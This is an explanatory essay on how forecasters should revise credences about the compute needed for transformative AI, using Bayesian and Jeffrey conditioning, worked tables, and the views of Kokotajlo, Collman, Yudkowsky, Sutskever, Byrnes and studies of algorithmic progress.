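This is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the old credence in H by P(e given H)/P(e). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists this ratio as the probability ratio. It compares how likely the evidence is if H is true with how likely it was overall. Collman's version of the rule differs from Kokotajlo's only by a factor that is the same for every hypothesis, so the same hypotheses always gain the most under both.

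In the coin game, the probability of heads on y is 1/2, which gives these results:

| Hypothesis | Probability of heads on y if it is true | Multiplier | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| You scored 2 | 1 | 2 | 25% → 50% |
| You scored 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% → 50% |
| You scored 1 or 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 75% → 50% |
| You scored 3 | 0 | 0 | 25% → 0% |

If H entails e, the multiplier is 1/P(e), its maximum, and the credence rises. If H and e are independent, the multiplier is 1 and the credence does not change. If H makes e less likely, the multiplier is below 1 and the credence falls, even though H may still be true. The credence in "You scored 1 or 3" falls because seeing heads on y rules out two of the three coin results that would make it true, and doubling the probability of the third does not make up for the loss.

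Renormalising over compute levels divides the probability of every surviving level by P(e), the prior probability of the evidence. This is correct only if each of those levels entails the evidence. If the evidence is just that the requirement is at most 12 OOMs, they do, since a requirement of 3 OOMs, for example, is also at most 12. But people usually accept a bound because an argument has convinced them of something more specific, such as that present methods would work at that scale, and a low requirement need not entail that.

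The rule also limits how much learning an upper bound, and nothing else, can raise any credence. Cotra's distribution gives about 50% probability to a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP or less, so someone who shares it and then becomes certain of that bound can at most double her credence in anything else. If she had started with 90% credence in the bound, no other credence could rise by more than a ninth of its earlier value.

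### Two meanings of "no bearing"

Kokotajlo and Collman were also talking past each other. Collman suggested that a reader might accept the argument for 12 OOMs and conclude that it "doesn't say anything" about 4 OOMs. Kokotajlo thought this would support his view. He reasoned that if the argument has no bearing on low compute requirements, it can't count against them, so their probability should rise in proportion with that of the other remaining hypotheses.

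Collman meant that the credence in 4 OOMs would stay the same in absolute terms. He imagined someone who believes that 4 OOMs will be enough if and only if "zwomples", a made-up technology, work. She gives them a 20% chance of working. If the argument about 12 OOMs has nothing to do with zwomples, her credence in 4 OOMs should still be 20% afterwards. All of the probability she had put above 12 OOMs then has to go to levels other than 4.

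A hypothesis cannot keep both its absolute credence and its ratio to every surviving rival. If it did, the rivals would keep their old credences too, and nothing would absorb the freed probability. The ratio between two hypotheses changes according to how strongly each predicts the evidence:

new ratio of H₁ to H₂ = old ratio × P(e given H₁) / P(e given H₂)

In the coin game, a score of 1 starts out twice as likely as a score of 2. Heads on y is half as likely given a score of 1 as given a score of 2, so learning that y landed heads changes the ratio to 2 × 1/2, or 1. The credence in a score of 1 stays the same, while the credence in a score of 2 rises to match it.

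Kokotajlo found it odd that his argument would rule out more of the range under 7 OOMs, which his post had not discussed, than of the range from 7 to 12. Collman answered that the result depends on how the evidence affects each hypothesis, whatever the post discusses. For example, looking at coin y gives you no information about coin x, but it changes how a score that depends only on x compares with one that depends on both.

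### A model with two variables

Kokotajlo then built a small model of what he took Collman to mean. Its two variables are whether new ideas come soon and whether current methods scale. If new ideas come soon, transformative AI takes fewer than 7 OOMs. If they don't but current methods scale, it takes between 7 and 12. If neither happens, it takes more than 12. These levels refer to first-system compute because they depend on future ideas.

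Kokotajlo gave no numbers. Suppose we assign a credence of 0.3 to new ideas coming soon and 0.5 to current methods scaling, and treat the two as independent, which they may not be.

| Ideas come soon | Current methods scale | OOMs | Credence before | Credence after learning that methods scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Under 7 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | 30% |
| Yes | No | Under 7 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% | 0% |
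| No | Yes | 7 to 12 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | 70% |
| No | No | Over 12 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% | 0% |

The credences for under 7, 7 to 12 and over 12 OOMs start at 30%, 35% and 35%. Learning that current methods scale changes them to 30%, 70% and 0%. The middle range doubles because it entails that current methods scale, and it gains all the probability that the high range loses. The low range stays at 30% because it depends only on whether new ideas come soon.

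Naive renormalising deletes the 35% at the top and divides the other two credences by 0.65, which gives 46%, 54% and 0%. This is right for someone who has learned only that the answer is at most 12 OOMs. But she should then be at most 77% confident that current methods scale (0.5/0.65), since early ideas could also explain why the answer isn't higher. If she accepted the bound because an argument convinced her that current methods scale, she can't consistently adopt the 46%.

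Kokotajlo said that this view made a fair amount of sense, but he disagreed with one assumption, that current methods will need between 7 and 12 OOMs if they scale. He thought they might need far fewer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they need fewer than 7, given that they scale and no ideas come soon. The probability of the low range then starts at 37%, because the range includes some cases in which current methods are enough. Learning that current methods scale raises that probability to 44%, while naive renormalising would raise it to 57%.

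So the probability of the low range can rise, but not necessarily in proportion. Collman was confident that, in practice, the right answer for low compute levels lies somewhere between renormalising their probabilities and leaving them unchanged, but he did not claim to know where.

### When the bound is only probable

Few people become certain of a bound like this. Kokotajlo himself gave transformative AI only a 90% chance with 12 more orders of magnitude of compute. The rule so far covers only evidence that a person becomes certain of.

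The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a gambler who believes that a racehorse called Mudrunner does exceptionally well on muddy courses. She sees heavy clouds and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, without becoming certain. To work out her new credence that Mudrunner will win, she takes her credence in a win on a muddy course and her credence in a win on a dry one, and weights them by her new credences in mud and no mud. In general, if her credence in E changes to q, her new credence in H should be:

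q × P(H given E) + (1 − q) × P(H given not E)

Suppose she gives Mudrunner a 60% chance of winning on a muddy course and 20% on a dry one. If the clouds raise her credence in mud from 30% to 80%, her credence in a win rises from 32% to 52%. This procedure is called Jeffrey conditioning. When q is 100%, it gives the same answer as the ordinary rule.

In the two-variable model, suppose a reader becomes 90% confident that current methods scale. For each range, she takes nine-tenths of its credence if they do scale and one-tenth of its credence if they don't:

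- Under 7 OOMs: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 30% = 30%
- 7 to 12 OOMs: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 0% = 63%
- Over 12 OOMs: 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 70% = 7%

She now gives 93% to 12 OOMs or fewer. This is higher than her 90% confidence in current methods because, if those methods fail, new ideas might still come early enough for 12 OOMs to be enough. Her probability for the low range still hasn't changed.

She gets a different answer if she applies the 90% directly to the claim that the requirement is 12 OOMs or less. The ranges then have probabilities of about 42%, 48% and 10%. Jeffrey's formula is the same in both cases, so before using it she has to decide which claim her reading has made more probable.

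According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula applies only if the change in the credence in E is the only immediate effect of the experience. The gambler meets this condition if the clouds affect her view of Mudrunner only by making mud more likely, but not if she also notices the horse limping. Similarly, Kokotajlo's post may make a reader more confident that current methods scale and also change her opinion about how soon new ideas will come. She would then have to adjust for both. Grünwald and Halpern find that the conditions for safely applying Jeffrey's rule to coarse hypotheses are even stricter than those for ordinary renormalising.

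Jeffrey conditioning also has trouble when evidence later turns out to be unreliable, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Weisberg. Suppose someone glances at a jelly bean and becomes fairly confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting was misleading, her confidence should drop. But before the glance, the lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour, and Jeffrey conditioning preserves that independence, so learning about the lighting doesn't change her confidence. A reader who becomes 90% confident that current methods scale, and then finds an error in the calculations that persuaded her, has the same problem. She can avoid it by using finer hypotheses from the start, which separate "current methods scale and the argument is sound" from "current methods scale but the argument is flawed".

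### Why the argument was about 12 OOMs

Kokotajlo himself pointed out a complication in his choice to write about 12 OOMs rather than 6. As with the jailer's answer in the prisoners' puzzle, the choice may itself be informative. A reader might think that he would have made the case for 6 if he could, and so take his choice as some evidence that 6 OOMs would not be enough.

Suppose the starting credences are again 30%, 35% and 35%, and an author knows roughly how much compute is needed. If fewer than 7 OOMs are needed, he can truthfully write either that 6 are enough or that 12 are enough, and he picks at random. If the answer is between 7 and 12, he can only write that 12 are enough. If it is over 12, he can't write either post. The probability of reading a post about 12 OOMs is therefore 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.35, or 50%. After reading it, a reader should assign 30% to the low range and 70% to the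 middle one.

These figures match those in the two-variable model, but here they depend entirely on how the author chooses his subject, not on whether ideas and scaling are independent. If he would have written about 12 OOMs in either case, the probability of the low range rises to 46%, as it does with naive renormalising.

Kokotajlo said he had good reasons for choosing 12 extra OOMs, which supports the second calculation. He also accepted that a scenario's details can be evidence against lower figures. His calculations for Crystal Nights, the project that evolves creatures in a virtual world, are probably evidence that a version with only 6 extra OOMs would fail. He doubted this would change many minds, since few readers would have expected the smaller version to work.

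### Where the original credences came from

Collman first replied to the bridge example that the right update depends on how a person arrived at their credences. They may have set a credence directly, by judging how likely a particular approach is to work. Or they may have set it relative to other credences, or given a hypothesis whatever probability was left after assigning the rest.

Three hypothetical forecasters each start with 20% on a low compute requirement, 50% on a middle one and 30% on a high one. They all then rule out the high requirement, for reasons that don't bear on any credence they set directly.

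| How the forecaster set her credences | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, before the news | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| She judged a low-compute approach directly and spread the rest over higher levels | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| She judged only how likely the levels were relative to one another | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| She judged a middle-compute approach directly and gave the low level part of what was left | 50% | 50% | 0% |

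The first forecaster's case is like Collman's example. She has a reason for her 20%, and the news doesn't affect that reason. The second has no views about particular approaches, much as you have none about the bridge, so she renormalises. The third has a reason for her 50% on the middle level. Her credence in the low level was only a share of the remainder, so all the probability removed from the high level moves to the low level.

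The three forecasters had identical credences before the news, and all three updated according to the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Bayesian rules alone often cannot settle whether new evidence should raise or lower a credence, because that depends on the details of the person's starting credences. A distribution over OOMs leaves those details out. To know how a forecaster should respond to a bound, we would need to know why she put 20% on the low level.

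Collman thought renormalising was a good default for someone who knows nothing about what her credences are based on. In the coin game, if you had never heard of the coins and knew only that the three scores had probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, it would make sense to renormalise after learning that 3 was impossible. He allowed that Kokotajlo might be right about people who form their forecasts mostly from an outside view, without examining particular approaches. But he thought many people have specific reasons for expecting a low requirement, such as believing that a certain kind of system will generalise well. Kokotajlo conceded that nobody is completely ignorant of how his argument bears on the alternatives, but he still thought most readers should update roughly as he had described.

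Collman's forecaster might also never have considered Y before she heard of it, so she would have no earlier credence in it or view about how its success would affect the other possibilities. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to keep the ratios between the possibilities she had already considered and make room for the new one. If two old theories stood at 1 to 2 and she gives a new theory a weight of 3, the ratios become 1 to 2 to 3, and the first theory falls from a third to a sixth. This proposal applies to theories that cannot both be true. Approaches X and Y could both work, so hearing of Y gives her no reason to lower her credence that X works, though it may well lower her credence that X will succeed first.

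## Which new-idea hypotheses a bound counts against

Whether a compute bound should lower someone's credence in a hypothesis depends on how probable the bound would be if the hypothesis were true. "AI needs a breakthrough" is too vague to give that probability. Someone who says it may believe that present methods would fail with any amount of compute, that they would work but need too much compute, or just that somebody will find a method that needs less compute first.

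### Needed ideas

If transformative AI needs a new idea, present methods will fail without it at any affordable scale. One possible reason is that no amount of compute would be enough, and an upper bound on the compute that present methods need contradicts this hypothesis. A reader who is certain that the methods of 2020 would have worked with 10³⁵ FLOP must give the hypothesis zero credence. If she is 90% sure of the bound, she can give it at most 10%, and less if she also thinks present methods might need 10³⁷ FLOP, because that possibility takes up part of the remaining 10%.

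Present methods might also fail only because they need more compute than anyone can buy. A bound of 10³⁵ FLOP doesn't rule this out, since that is five billion times the compute used to train GPT-4. Someone who thinks no developer will ever get past 10³⁰ FLOP can accept the bound and still say a new idea is needed.

Yudkowsky's prediction that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3 implies that a new idea is needed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he adds that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in 2040, its makers will reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take". He has his imaginary opponents reply that the 2020 framework already allows for new ideas, because it halves the compute requirement every two or three years. He answers by applying that rate to the past. It would mean that researchers could have matched GPT-2 with designs from before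 2017 and only about twice the compute. It would also mean that they could have played professional-level Go with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the system that actually did so. He finds both claims hard to believe.

If he is right, some past ideas reduced the compute needed for a task by far more than half every few years. But his test can't distinguish between an idea that was necessary and one that only saved a very large amount of compute. Nobody has tested whether the techniques of 2006 would have worked with, say, a billion times AlphaGo's compute or would have failed with any amount.

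Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, also thinks something is missing. In Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he says that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out". His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a less successful career than a student who did very well after 100 hours.

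Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. But a hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and 10³⁵ FLOP is nearly ten OOMs above GPT-4. His remarks leave open what today's methods would do with a billion times more compute, so they fit both the view that these methods would never work, which a 10³⁵ bound rules out, and the view that they would cost too much, which it doesn't rule out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is vaguer still. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes him as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed".

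Which hypotheses a bound counts against also depends on which methods are considered present ones. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks appearing in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, and the transformer, the design behind large language models (LLMs), in 2017. The question is then how far back the most recent common ancestor of the first AGI and today's LLMs will be. On its account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be LLMs, while Gary Marcus, another prominent sceptic, expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

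If a reader accepts the upper bound of 10³⁵ FLOP because she thinks Amp(GPT-7), Kokotajlo's giant language model, would work, she has to reject the claim that LLMs can't lead to transformative AI. If she accepts it because she thinks OmegaStar, his giant game-player, would work, LLMs may still be the wrong design, but she has to deny that replacing them takes an idea nobody has had.

### When a search would find the idea

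The claim that transformative AI needs a new idea doesn't contradict the claim that a given amount of compute would be enough. Suppose that 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolutionary search would be enough, and that every transformative system must contain some mechanism that present networks lack. Both can be true, because the search might find the mechanism.

The search bound contradicts the claim that a person must think of the mechanism before anyone can build the system. Someone who claims only that the finished system must contain the mechanism should barely change her mind. Suppose she has 60% credence that a mechanism is missing. She thinks the search has an 85% chance of working if one is missing and a 98% chance if none is, since it then has less to find. Learning that the search would work lowers her credence from 60% to 57%, whereas a bound on present methods would have lowered it to zero.

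Yudkowsky's comments on evolutionary estimates fit this pattern. He says an evolutionary search would take an insane amount of compute, but he never argues that it would fail. He says its main appeal was that "it didn't require having any idea whatsoever of what you were doing". He expected the compute actually needed to be far lower because people would learn better ways to build a mind.

The search bound implies that finding the missing idea would take at most 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nobody can run that much computation, so for now people would still have to find the idea some other way. If a search did find it, later systems could use the same design without repeating the search.

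Instead of imitating evolution, a developer might spend a great deal of compute running AI researchers built with present methods, and they might find what those methods lack. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects LLMs to help researchers the way programming libraries and search engines do. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that LLMs struggle more the further they get from what people have already done or written about.

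In *Foom & Doom 1* he also argues that a simple idea can take people a long time to find. He writes that many people were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. If LLMs did find the missing idea by themselves, he could still say that they lack it, because they would have invented their own replacement.

### A needed idea that would also be cheap

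Byrnes thinks a new idea is both necessary and a shortcut. In his view, LLMs will never reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers add to them, because they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. Once somebody discovers that core, he expects that a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level system. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He uses GPT-4 as the comparison, which makes that 2 × 10²² FLOP.

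Byrnes's evidence that this core exists is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. There are dozens of conflicting theories of how it works. The design of the whole brain fits in a fairly small genome, and the brain has produced farming, science and computers without any change to that design. He concludes that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

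This is the lifetime bound again, and it cannot count against the hypothesis that a new idea is needed, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. It also adds little new information, since everyone already knew that people can learn. It should change the credences only of someone who had not thought through what that implies.

One objection is that evolution did most of the learning in advance, and a baby starts with the results. Patel raised a version of this with Sutskever, who agrees that evolution probably helped us a great deal with vision and movement. But he argues that people also learn mathematics and programming more reliably than models do, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He takes this as a sign that people may simply have better machine learning. He adds that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would raise the lifetime figure.

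A bound on present methods would count against only part of Byrnes's view. A reader who becomes convinced that Amp(GPT-7) would work has to give up his claim that LLMs never will, but she has no new reason to doubt his claim about the graphics card, which he bases on his opinions about what the brain computes. Cotra almost rules out requirements below 10²³ FLOP on the grounds that some company would already have succeeded, but this reasoning applies only to methods that companies know about.

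The claim about LLMs also conflicts with the bound less sharply than it appears to, because Byrnes is talking about superintelligence, AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. LLMs might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without getting that far. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that they would plateau. He told Liron Shapira that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He had meant that in some respects LLMs would never be as powerful as a human brain. But he also thinks they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. If that is right, it is hard to see how they could make the whole economy grow ten times faster.

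A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* questions the low compute figure. The commenter argues that developers would probably get a weaker version of the new method working first and run it on a large cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime, or about 10²⁷ FLOP. The new idea would then reduce the compute needed in the long run, but the first transformative system would still need a lot of compute.

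### Shortcut ideas

A shortcut idea only has to greatly reduce the compute needed for transformative AI. Sutskever gives a small example, the value function. When a model learns to solve long problems by trial and error, it usually gets no feedback until it has finished. A value function estimates how well the model is doing along the way, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he says "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", just more slowly.

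Savings can also build up from many smaller ideas. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If the requirement fell threefold every year for ten years, it would be about 59,000 times lower without any single breakthrough. Byrnes considers this picture somewhat misleading and doesn't think it would apply to AI that works like a brain.

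An upper bound on the compute that present methods would need leaves room for faster methods. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra making this point. She reasons that by the time developers can afford her route, somebody may well take either that route or a cheaper one. She expected her model to underestimate the probability of transformative AI in the long term, for example in 2075, because researchers would probably have found "an entirely different path" by then.

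Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a shortcut are mostly about incentives. He writes that people don't buy goods where they cost most and arrive latest, and that researchers similarly look for cheaper and faster ways to build AI than a forecaster's default method. He also thinks three decades is long enough for some big changes of approach in such a heavily researched field. Neither reason depends on whether the default method would work. If he learned that it would, he would have to abandon his prediction about the GPT design, but he could remain just as confident that there will be a shortcut.

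Karnofsky concedes something very close to this. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali keeps telling Yudkowsky to move his forecast towards the biological estimates, since he might be wrong. Karnofsky agrees that Cotra's report isn't much use for that, because he doesn't think it gives people who expect transformative AI soon for unrelated reasons a positive argument for changing their minds. His concession is about dates, but the same reasoning applies to credence in a shortcut. It also means that a person who already expects a shortcut can't count the bound as further support.

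Karnofsky has other reasons for doubt. When he wrote, deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he thought it was a mistake to be confident that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040. He also wouldn't bet on anyone building AGI software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades. These are good reasons to think a large shortcut unlikely before considering the bound, and the bound doesn't change them.

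For credence in a shortcut to stay the same, though, the reasons for it must really be separate from the question of whether present methods work. Suppose two people each give a shortcut a 30% chance of turning up within 20 years, and each has 60% credence that present methods would work with 10³⁵ FLOP. Anna relies on how hard researchers look for savings, and would say 30% whether or not present methods work. Beth sees the failures of today's models as a sign that a much better algorithm is waiting for someone to find it. She would give a shortcut 45% if present methods can't work and 20% if they can:

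0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

If both become certain of the bound, Anna stays at 30% and Beth falls to 20%.

### Unexpected payoff

Collman took low compute requirements seriously mainly because he thought that known methods, without any new idea, might combine or amplify one another in ways he hadn't foreseen, so that a little extra compute would have a very large effect. He guessed, without much thought, that such effects accounted for about 80% of his credence in transformative AI with fewer than 4 extra orders of magnitude of compute, and that the other 20% came from the possibility that developers would get there by doing something straightforward.

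For example, larger models might also become better at learning. Each extra operation would then achieve more than the one before, and harder tasks would need less extra compute than people expect. Collman illustrated this with a square root, an example he called silly. With square-root scaling, a task that seemed to need a million times more compute would need only a thousand times more.

He expected Kokotajlo's argument to have little effect on this hypothesis. As he understood it, the argument was that 12 OOMs would probably be enough even if nothing scaled surprisingly well. This is a claim about the case without surprises, and it doesn't make a surprise more or less likely.

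Suppose a reader gives 25% to an unexpected payoff and 75% to ordinary scaling, then learns that 12 OOMs would be enough under ordinary scaling:

| Hypothesis | Under 7 OOMs | 7 to 12 OOMs | Over 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected payoff, before | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Ordinary scaling, before | 6% | 39% | 30% |
| Unexpected payoff, after | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| Ordinary scaling, after | 10% | 65% | 0% |

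Her credence in a requirement under 7 OOMs rises from 26% to 30%, and all of the increase comes from ordinary scaling. If she had learned only that the requirement was no more than 12 OOMs, renormalising would have raised that credence to 38%. Her credence in an unexpected payoff would also have risen, from 25% to 35%, because a payoff makes it very likely that 12 OOMs will be enough.

So Collman's conclusion depends on how he read the post. Kokotajlo described its message as simply "12 OOMs is probably enough", which would favour the larger increase. Collman's reading seems closer to what persuades people in the post, at least for OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7). Both are enormous versions of systems that already existed and don't depend on a lucky interaction between methods. Collman said his own credence in a requirement below 4 OOMs rose only very slightly.

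### Training models to reason

Since 2024, developers have trained LLMs to reason at length before they answer. An LLM first learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a score. They give the model a problem, let it work through possibly thousands of steps, grade its solution, and use that grade to adjust every step that led to the solution.

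It is hard to say whether this was a new idea or an old method on a larger scale. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists it among a few landmark discoveries, with the transformer and the neural network, and *AGI, ASI, A\*I* counts reasoning models among the major advances since GPT-4. Sutskever described it to Patel as a move from one type of scaling to another. He had heard that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for learning to predict text. He thought that if somebody found a whole new way of training models, it would be unclear whether to call that scaling or just a better use of resources.

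Some of the gains come from neither ideas nor compute. Sutskever had also heard that every company has teams that only produce new environments to train models in. Epoch AI includes better data in its definition of software progress, and considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

The choice of label can reverse the effect of a bound. A hypothetical forecaster in 2020 has 60% credence that predicting text will be enough by itself, given 10³⁵ FLOP, 20% that it will be enough only if developers add reasoning training, and 20% that they will need something nobody yet knows about. She then becomes certain that the methods of 2020 would work with 10³⁵ FLOP.

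| Possibility | Before | After, if reasoning training is an old method | After, if it is a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text is enough | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Reasoning training is needed too | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Something unknown is needed | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The same bound either raises her credence that reasoning training is needed or eliminates it, depending on what she calls it.

She can avoid the problem by returning to the exact claim behind the bound. Kokotajlo's bound allows researchers five years of experiments on their faster machines. They already knew about language models, and reinforcement learning had already produced AlphaStar. With that much compute, some of them would probably have tried combining the two, so it makes sense to treat reasoning training as an old method for his bound.

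Yudkowsky's prediction was about the exact GPT architecture and the training techniques of 2021. Reasoning training can keep the architecture, but it changes what the model learns from. It therefore counts as new for his prediction, so the progress it has brought doesn't show that he was wrong.

The label matters less for people who say today that an idea is missing. Reasoning training is a present method, whatever it was in 2020, and Byrnes and Sutskever both knew about it when they made their claims. A bound on the methods of 2020 would also apply to the methods of 2026, because researchers still know the old ones. But a bound on the methods of 2026 might not apply to those of 2020. Recent progress could convince someone that today's methods would work with 10³⁵ FLOP, even if they still think the methods of 2020 would have failed.

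### Hypotheses and bounds

The table shows how each credence should change when a reader becomes certain of a bound. The last column covers only the claim that an algorithm as efficient as the brain's exists. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis makes the stronger claim that researchers with 2020 knowledge could have trained a transformative model about that efficiently, so it belongs in the column for present methods.

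| Hypothesis | Present methods would work | An evolutionary search would work | The brain's algorithm exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed idea: present designs fail at any scale | Falls to zero | Falls slightly if the search could find the idea; falls to zero if a person must think of it first | No change |
| Needed idea: present methods cost too much | Falls to zero only if developers can afford the stated amount | Falls only if developers can afford the search | No change |
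| Shortcut idea, for reasons unrelated to present methods | No change | No change | Rises for anyone who doubted that a shortcut was possible |
| Shortcut idea, inferred from the failures of present methods | Falls | Little change | Rises for anyone who doubted that a shortcut was possible |
| Unexpected payoff | No change if the argument assumes ordinary scaling; rises if it gives only a limit | Rises slightly at most | No change |

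## Whether new ideas depend on compute

A forecaster who accepts a bound on present methods can keep her credence in a shortcut idea unchanged only if the two are independent. In the earlier two-variable model, her credence in early ideas stayed at 30% because current methods were equally likely to scale with or without early ideas. Other assumptions give very different credences.

| Chance that current methods scale if ideas come soon | Chance if they don't | Overall chance that current methods scale | Credence in early ideas after learning that they scale |
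|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| 30% | 60% | 51% | 18% |

In the second row, her initial credence that ideas come early and current methods scale is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. Her initial credence that current methods scale without early ideas is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. If she learns that current methods scale, only these two cases remain, so her credence in early ideas becomes 24/52, or 46%. The same calculation for the third row gives 9/51, or 18%.

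If she learns only that the requirement is at most 12 OOMs, she can rule out just one case in this model, the one in which ideas come late and current methods fail. With the numbers in the third row, this case has a probability of 28%, and ruling it out raises her credence in early ideas to 42%. So her credence could rise to 42% or fall to 18%, depending on what she learns.

The second row would suit someone who thinks many different designs could produce intelligence. If she is right, researchers will probably find a better design soon, and existing designs will probably work with enough compute. The third row would suit Beth, who saw the failures of today's models as a sign that a much better algorithm was yet to be found. Others have the opposite intuition, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who takes the existence of a slow algorithm as a sign that there are faster ones.

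### Compute required and compute available

An upper bound applies to the compute a method requires, but many of the connections between ideas and compute involve how much compute researchers have.

Suppose a forecaster thinks new ideas have a 40% chance of coming soon if research budgets keep growing and a 20% chance if they stall. She considers growth and stalling equally likely, so she gives new ideas a 30% chance of coming soon. She then accepts that the methods of 2020 would have worked with 10³⁵ FLOP. If this doesn't change her view of budgets, she should stay at 30%, even though she thinks new ideas depend heavily on compute. If she takes it as a reason to expect investors to keep paying, and raises the chance of growth to 70%, the chance of new ideas coming soon rises to 34%.

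### Ideas come from experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

Many experiments fail. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. METR interviewed two of its most active contributors. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, most of the work went into ideas that failed.

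More or better researchers might get by with fewer experiments, by choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They reasoned that if the two are easy to exchange, a company will buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

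The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Above 1, they are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. At zero, hiring more researchers without buying more compute does not speed up research.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. When they measured research compute by how many such experiments it was enough to run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a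 σ near zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The estimates differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. It isn't clear from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they used a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That implies the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could afford never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

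If the baseline estimate is right, a lab with enough good researchers could keep finding ideas without more compute, whereas under the other estimate we should expect fewer ideas if compute stalls. But both estimates are about the compute available for research, so neither is a reason for a forecaster to change her credence in a shortcut when she learns how much compute present methods would need, unless learning this also changes her forecast of research budgets.

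### Ideas that pay off only at scale

An idea may also save a lot of compute in a large training run and very little in a small one. This does connect ideas to the compute required.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency that an earlier study had attributed to better language-model algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard type of language network before the transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data and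 other changes they did not test brought the total at small scale to only about 76-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The other innovations they tested gave about the same gain at every size.

Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated these gains:

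| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other innovations included | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale |

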